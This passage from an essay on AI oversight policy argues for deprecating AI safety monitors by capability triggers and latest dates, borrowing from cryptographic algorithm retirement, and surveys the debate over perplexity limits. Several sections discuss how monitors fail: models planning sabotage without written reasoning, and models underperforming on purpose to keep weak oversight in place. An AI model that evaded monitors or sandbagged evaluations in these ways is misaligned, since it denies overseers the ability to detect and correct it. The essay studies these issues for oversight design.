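Suppose a safety case requires a developer to catch 90% of planted sabotage attempts. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 92%, so it is enough by itself while its status is "acceptable". On a later model it catches only 75%, and a second monitor, which watches actions, catches 70%. If the two miss attempts independently, together they catch 1 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 92.5%, which is enough while the first monitor is "deprecated". Once the first monitor is "disallowed", only the second monitor's 70% counts and the developer needs something better, though it should keep the first monitor running.

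The multiplication is valid only if the two monitors' misses are independent. If every attempt that gets past the first monitor also gets past the second, the pair catches no more than 75% of attempts. Testers would have to plant attempts and measure the combined rate directly.

NIST's definition of "deprecated" lets the data owner decide whether to accept the risk, and that part does not carry over to AI safety. The data owner usually suffers at least some of the loss if the decision turns out badly, but most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people outside the company that developed it. Someone other than the developer should probably decide whether the remaining evidence is enough.

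### Deriving the trigger

Suppose the ability that breaks a technique doubles every d months, the technique's assumption fails when ability reaches a level c\*, and a replacement takes L months to build, check and deploy. During those L months ability doubles L/d times, so it grows by a factor of 2 to the power L/d. To have the replacement ready in time, work must start when ability reaches

c\* ÷ 2^(L/d)

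This is Mosca's inequality in different units. If ability today is a, the assumption fails in d × log₂(c\*/a) months, which corresponds to Z. The lead time L corresponds to Y, and X is zero for a monitor that only has to work while the model runs. The simplest schedule would deprecate the technique at the trigger level and disallow it at c\*.

The figures in this example of chain-of-thought monitoring are assumed. Without written reasoning, models can now solve problems that take a person 4 minutes. The assumption behind monitoring fails once that time reaches 60 minutes, and replacing the method takes 24 months.

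| | Ability doubles every 9 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings during the lead time | 2.7 | 6 |
| Growth during the lead time | 6.3-fold | 64-fold |
| Trigger level | 9.4 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Time until the assumption fails | 35 months | 16 months |
| When work must start | In 11 months | 8 months ago |

At the slower growth rate, the developer has almost a year before it needs to start work on the replacement. At the faster rate, models had already passed the trigger before the 4-minute measurement was made, and the replacement will be 8 months late even if work starts today.

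A trigger and a date start the work at different times only if the growth forecast is wrong. Suppose the work takes 24 months and the developer expects a doubling time of 9 months, but the true figure is 6, so that the assumption fails after 23 months. A developer who scheduled the work by date would begin in month 11 and have 12 months to do it. With the 9.4-minute trigger, the developer would begin in month 7 and have 16 months. The trigger recovers only part of the lost time because the developer also used the expected doubling time to set its level.

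More recent measurements make the situation worse than either column of the table shows. The UK AI Security Institute's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 30.9 minutes, less than one doubling short of 60 minutes. Two models are too few to estimate a doubling time, but the conclusion hardly depends on its exact value. With a 24-month lead time, the trigger has already passed unless ability is doubling more slowly than once every 25 months. Even if Astra's training data included some of the test problems and its true figure is half as large, the trigger has passed unless the doubling time is longer than a year. On the assumed values of c\* and L, work on a replacement should already be well under way.

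The formula assumes smooth growth, and the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra shows why that is a weakness. Sol measured 3.6 minutes, well below a trigger of 9.4 minutes, and Astra measured more than three times the trigger. A developer using that trigger would have had no warning and, at a doubling time of 9 months, less than 9 of the 24 months it needed. One remedy is to divide the trigger by the largest jump a single new model might bring. Dividing 9.4 by the 8.6-fold jump between these two models gives a trigger of 1.1 minutes, which Sol had already passed.

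The least certain number is c\*, which could be far from 60 minutes in either direction. If it were 10 hours, the assumption would last another 3.3 doublings, or about 30 months at the slower rate. Developers could narrow the range by asking models to carry out harmless versions of sabotage without writing down the plan, and recording the difficulty at which the monitor starts to miss them. OpenAI's hidden maths problems were a step towards this. Until many more such results exist, a careful developer would use the low end of the range and sometimes replace a monitor earlier than necessary.

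### What a latest date adds

A trigger has no effect if nobody measures the capability. The test might saturate, the developer might delay running it, or experts might disagree about the result, as METR and Anthropic did over the July models. In each case, a rule based only on a trigger leaves the technique's status unchanged. A latest date retires the technique by default, so anyone who wants to keep relying on it has to produce new evidence.

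The latest date can come from the same formula, using the last trusted measurement and the fastest plausible growth. If the last measurement was 4 minutes and ability might double every 4 months, the assumption could fail in just under 16 months, so the technique would be disallowed 15 months after the measurement. If testers measure 5 minutes on a new model a year later, the assumption could last another 14 months from then, and the latest date becomes almost a year later. If they take no new measurement, the date stays the same. For Astra, the same calculation gives less than four months from the measurement.

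A latest date gives the developer a reason to test promptly and to let outsiders see the results. It would also make extensions less arbitrary than the one NIST granted to 1,024-bit RSA, because only a new measurement could justify them. A latest date will sometimes retire a technique that still works, but this matters less when the technique can keep running after it is retired.

Anthropic has adopted a similar but much smaller rule. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait begins when the model is complete, so no one has to interpret a threshold. Two weeks is long enough to run tests but far too short to replace a monitor that fails them. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January,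 mainly to improve weight security and alignment. That delay allows more work on safeguards but is still far shorter than the assumed 24 months.

### Preparing to switch

Anything that shortens the lead time raises the trigger. With a doubling time of 4 months, cutting L from 24 months to 12 would raise the trigger from 0.9 minutes to 7.5. Cryptographers have also worked on shortening the lead time, because replacing an algorithm is typically slow and costly and disrupts operations, as NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* explains. In their white paper, Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025, updated by NIST in June 2026) apply cryptographic agility to hardware and infrastructure as well as software, and expect systems to stay secure and keep running during the change.

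Two practices in PQShield's *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39*, a vendor's summary of the NIST paper, have fairly direct AI equivalents. The first is to separate policy from mechanism, for example by listing the permitted algorithms in a configuration file. An AI developer could keep a register of each claim in its safety case and the techniques that support it. When a technique's status changed, the register would show which claims had lost support, including those that depended on it only indirectly.

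Old and new methods can also run together during the transition. A hybrid signature is valid only if both of its component signatures are valid. Similarly, an AI system could be allowed to take an action only if neither the old monitor nor the new one flagged it. This would catch more harmful actions but also block more harmless ones. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the pair could block almost 2% of them.

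Overlap also lets the developer estimate roughly how many sabotage attempts both monitors miss, a benefit cryptographers do not need. Suppose that during a month of testing the old monitor catches 40 attempts, the new one catches 30, and 24 of these are the same. The new monitor caught 24 of the old one's 40, or 60%. If it also catches 60% of all attempts, its 30 catches imply a total of about 50. The two monitors together found 46, so roughly 4 escaped both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. The estimate will be too low if some attempts are hard for both monitors to detect.

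The comparison works only while the old monitor still catches a good share of attempts. A developer that waits until the old monitor has failed will have nothing to check the new one against. The lead time should therefore include several months of overlap, which lowers the trigger capability further.

Agility is harder for AI than for cryptography. A server can switch from one key-exchange method to another because both produce a shared secret key. A monitor of written reasoning produces passages that a person can read, while one that reads a network's internal activity may produce only a score. Switching between them would require new procedures for the staff who investigate alerts, on top of the retesting that each new model requires. A register and a period of overlap are possible now, but administrators probably won't be able to swap techniques through a configuration file for a long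 time.

### The dispute over what to measure

AI developers have recently begun to argue in public about which measurement should set a common limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Suppose a model predicts a four-token passage one token at a time, giving the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Its logarithm is the *loss* that developers reduce during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

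Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they reveal the company's progress to competitors.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed using the idea to set shared limits for developers. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI did not specify who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to any that did not.

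Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that every developer already tracks. It may also be a better basis for limits than computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought it much better because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would capture those gains if they improved pretraining.

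Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, summarizes them.

Kaplan first objects that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own graph supports him. As thezvi reads it, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly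 all the progress came from later training.

The second drawback is that developers could easily game the measure. A company could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might disagree about whether a company was gaming the measure if it changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time.

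Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining, meant to protect monitoring, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. If he is right, the limit could make monitoring more necessary. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

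Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, with a reasonable third party judging compliance. They point out that a perplexity limit is at least harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. They also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for comparing companies, which would resolve one of the four difficulties Pachocki himself raised.

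A more basic problem with using perplexity to retire a particular technique is that nobody can work out the score at which a model could plan sabotage silently. Pachocki also listed perplexity's detachment from evaluations that people can act on, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Perplexity may still be informative about silent reasoning, which a model does without the long written chains that reinforcement learning encourages. thezvi sees a large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and silent mathematics improved sharply over part of the same period. The two improvements only coincided in time, and in one company's models, but it would be worth testing for the same pattern in others.

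Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss. Only one, a model's ability to evade monitoring, directly measures what would make a monitor fail. The other two measure the general pace of progress, which helps estimate the doubling time.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of companies' computing power that goes to research on capabilities, which would not require measuring ability. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. The cap could not show whether a monitor still works, but it could give developers more time to replace one. If the cap lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 8, the trigger in the example would rise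 from 0.9 minutes to 7.5.

| Measure | Proposed by | Use in retiring a monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Pachocki | Estimating the pace of pretraining | Omits reinforcement learning |
| Overall capability after training | Kaplan | Estimating the general pace | Does not isolate silent reasoning |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Kaplan | Setting the trigger itself | A model can underperform |
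| How much AI speeds up AI research | Kaplan | Warning that ability may soon double faster | Experts read the evidence differently |
| Share of computing power spent on capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | Lengthening the doubling time | Unrelated to any one ability |

### Who sets the level, and who can move it

A developer that chooses its own trigger has an incentive to set it high. Setting c\* at 120 minutes instead of 60 lets the developer rely on the old monitor for one more doubling, or 4 to 9 more months.

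The obvious answer is for someone else to set the threshold and run the test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and monitor key metrics. These evaluators could help run the test, though Anthropic could still choose the threshold. Confidentiality need not prevent outsiders from checking a result. When Anthropic redacted evidence from its November assessment, METR could still disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator with the same rights could announce that a model had crossed the threshold without revealing how the model worked.

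A capability trigger is harder to apply to a model that underperforms on purpose. A low score keeps the old monitor in place, so a model that wanted weak oversight would have a reason to do badly, and its developer would have little reason to look for hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train a model further to draw out abilities that a company has concealed, and the same method might work on abilities that the model itself conceals. A rule could also keep a trigger in force once a model has reached it, even if a later model scores lower.

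The latest date limits the damage from underperformance but does not remove it. If a model shows 4 minutes of ability but really has 16, the calculation is off by two doublings. At a doubling time of 4 months, that makes the latest date 8 months too late. Evaluators who suspect underperformance should calculate from the last model whose score they trust, even if that makes the date uncomfortably early.

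The pressure to move a trigger will be greatest just before a model reaches it, when the developer has already paid for the model and competitors may be close behind. Larsen and colleagues describe a related problem with limits on perplexity. Researchers keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevents them from using, so a company that broke the rule, or persuaded others to relax it, could catch up very quickly. A trigger that held back a model until a replacement monitor was ready would create the same temptation. Raising the limit in small steps, with new tests at each one, would at least prevent the unused progress from arriving all at once.

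The rules could also make a trigger easier to lower than to raise. Lowering it could take effect immediately, since developers should respond without delay to new evidence that a monitor is failing. Raising it could require approval from an outside evaluator and six months' notice, so that a developer could not raise it for a model about to be released. Six months is an assumed figure, and the wait would be frustrating when the original trigger was plainly too strict. But the developer would need evidence that its monitor still works on harder tasks to justify the higher trigger, and it could use the wait to gather that evidence.
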